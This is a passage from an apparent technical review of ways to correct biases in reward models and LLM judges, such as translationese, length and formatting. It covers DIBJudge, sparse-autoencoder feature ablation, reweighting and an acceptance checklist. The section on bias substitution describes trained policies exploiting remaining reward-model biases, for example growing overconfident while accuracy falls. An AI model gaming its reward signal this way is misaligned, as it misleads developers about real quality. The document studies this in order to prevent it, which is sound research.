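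Another of the paper's experiments points to a different explanation, which is that the pairs probably differed in something besides origin, such as factual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell human text from machine-translated text using only the judge's internal representations. It was right 82.4% of the time with an ordinary fine-tuned judge and 96.1% with DIBJudge's second channel, but 50.3% with the first channel, no better than guessing. A judge that can't detect a text's origin should not consistently prefer human text, yet DIBJudge chose it in 92% of its consistent verdicts. The first channel could also contain traces of origin that a linear classifier misses.

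The 82.4% means that a linear method such as projection can access much of the information about origin in an ordinary judge, but not that projection could remove this information without damaging anything else.

### Whether the judge can still recognise a bad translation

A judge that ignores every trace of translation might also overlook bad translation. The bias channel learns how predictable a text is, and Zhang and colleagues want the judge to disregard predictability because translated text tends to be predictable. But garbled sentences are unpredictable, so a judge trained this way could lose one of its best means of detecting them.

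DIBJudge can evidently still recognise factual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the tests described earlier where the machine text contained a planted error, DIBJudge on average chose the faulty text less often than the ordinary fine-tuned judge in each of the three language groups on each of the three datasets. In the languages with little data, for example, its score on Aya's open-ended answers was 0.164, compared with 0.266 for the ordinary judge. DIBJudge also did better than mR3 on the parts of MM-Eval that test linguistic knowledge (90.5% against 84.9%) and unwanted mixing of languages (74.2% against 67.3%).

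None of this shows how the judge would treat 遭受, the literal verb for "suffer" that Chinese speakers don't use for illness. The planted errors changed facts, so a judge could reject the faulty text on factual grounds alone. A more direct test would compare two accurate versions of an answer, one with 遭受 and one with the natural 患上, and the judge should choose 患上. The M-RewardBench task of choosing the better of two translations could supply further cases. The judge should also have no strong preference between a native answer and a translation that native readers find just as good. If it had no preference in either comparison, it would have lost its ability to recognize unnatural wording along with its bias.

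### Switching off features or neurons

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to correct finished reward models more selectively than projection does. They use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal state as a large set of features, with only a few active at once. A single feature is often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and matching versions without it. They ranked features by how strongly and consistently each responded to the formatting, then set the top ten to zero. This required no retraining of the reward models and raised accuracy in RM-Bench's hard setting by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

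The method requires an autoencoder for the model that the reward model was built from. The available autoencoders reproduced the reward models' internal states well only in the first ten layers. Even there, passing a response through the autoencoder without removing anything changed its score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer. Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers, which process the surface of a text. Features for word order or literal phrasing might lie deeper, where the autoencoders are less reliable.

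Shinoda and colleagues ask what the scores would be if two responses did not differ in five unwanted features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity follows it most closely and fix those neurons at their median values, so that their activity no longer varies between responses. The share of words that also occur in the prompt matters for translated data because, as explained earlier, translating prompts and responses separately can reduce it.

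In RM-Bench's hard setting, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM, a two-billion-parameter reward model, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Unlike the length corrections in the table above, the method barely lowered accuracy in the easy setting, but it also corrected much less. It requires searching for the best number of neurons to fix for each feature, and the researchers ran 100 trials for each reward model. Fixing a neuron that follows length also removes any other information the neuron carries.

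### Reweighting the training data

A developer who still has the training data can instead reweight the pairs and retrain. In the earlier worked example, the translated response won 2,800 of 4,000 mixed pairs, which gave translated text a bonus of 0.85. Giving each of those wins a weight of 1,200/2,800, or about 0.43, makes their total weight equal to that of the losses and reduces the bonus to zero.

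This reweighting is safe only if translation was the sole difference between the responses. In the fuller version of the example, the translated response was often longer, and the true bonuses were 0.38 for translation and 1.23 for length. The same reweighting leaves the length bonus at 1.23 and changes the translation bonus to −0.47, which replaces a small preference for translated text with a slightly larger penalty, even though wins and losses are now balanced. Balancing wins and losses separately for pairs where the translated response was longer and pairs where it was shorter would remove both bonuses.

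Reweighting also makes the training data less informative. In the data from Dang and colleagues, where translated responses lost 91% of the time, the few that won would have to carry half the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 100 pairs weighted this way would be about as informative as 33 equally weighted pairs, and a few wrong labels among the nine wins could badly distort training. The translated responses also came from a weaker model, so many of them probably lost because they were worse. Forcing wins and losses to be equal would teach the reward model to overlook real differences in quality.

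### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one bias from a reward model can make a policy exploit another. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, but the policy then writes new ones, in which the same features may be related differently. The paper calls it bias substitution when another bias shifts and the responses' true quality doesn't improve.

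A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose that a reward model's score adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of expressed confidence. Suppose also that the policy's longer answers tend to be more hesitant, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6. If the features follow a normal distribution, the best policy under the KL penalty shifts their averages by

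Σg / β,

where g contains the two bonuses and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the features in the starting policy's responses. With β at 1, the shifts in standard deviations are:

| Scores used in training | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Length bonus removed | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The correction removed the length bonus but didn't change the bonus for confidence. Longer answers were more hesitant, so the length bonus had been reducing confidence. Without the length bonus, the policy becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the policy's responses, confidence would rise by 0.5 with either the original or the corrected scores.

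The result therefore depends on the starting policy, which a fixed set of test responses doesn't describe. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test data. One policy improves with no side effects, one improves while another bias shifts, one suffers bias substitution, and one gets worse without any other bias shifting. No score calculated from the test data can distinguish these cases, even if the data include the true quality of every test response. Measuring quality and the other biases in the responses of policies trained with and without the correction is enough to distinguish them.

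One experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each figure is an average over four training runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
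| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who relied on a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed the damage. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same after training without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

This result is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts. Fein and colleagues had found that the Skywork reward model penalises long correct solutions in mathematics, so the added penalty may have made an existing overcorrection worse.

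Lamparth and colleagues also retested published corrections on five reward models. One of these, a fitted length correction, reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. This figure was misleading because a policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. In one case, the accuracy of the chosen mathematics solutions fell by 3.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues' projection did better and improved results for four of the five reward models, though the two papers share several authors.

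Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to show that a correction removed one bias without another taking its place. Twelve showed that the trained policy or chosen responses improved, but did not track a specified set of other biases.

These experiments were all in English, and none corrected a preference for or against translationese. The argument still applies to translated data, because translationese is correlated with other features, such as length and the number of connectives. If a policy no longer gains reward by sounding native, its responses might become longer, more formal or more repetitive, depending on how these features are correlated in its own writing.

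### An acceptance check

Before using a corrected reward model or judge, a developer can compare it with the original in four ways.

1. **The targeted bias.** Compare scores for native answers and equally good translations of them, always within the same prompt. Use new prompts and at least one translation system that played no part in the correction. The gap should shrink towards zero without reversing.
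2. **Other biases.** Measure the effects of length, formatting, expressed confidence, agreement with the user and resemblance to a particular model's writing. A change in any of these needs an explanation, even if overall accuracy has improved.
3. **Accuracy on native text.** Use correct and wrong answers written by native speakers, since a translated benchmark can miss the problem. Add pairs of good and bad translations to check that the model still objects to real faults.
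4. **The trained policy.** Run short training with the original scores and with the corrected ones, starting from at least two policies from different model families. If that is too expensive, have each version choose the best of many responses. Then measure accuracy and the other biases in the results, and ask native readers to rate their fluency. Corrections often bring scores closer together, which has the same effect on training as a larger β, so the developer should rescale the corrected scores to their original spread before comparing the two policies.
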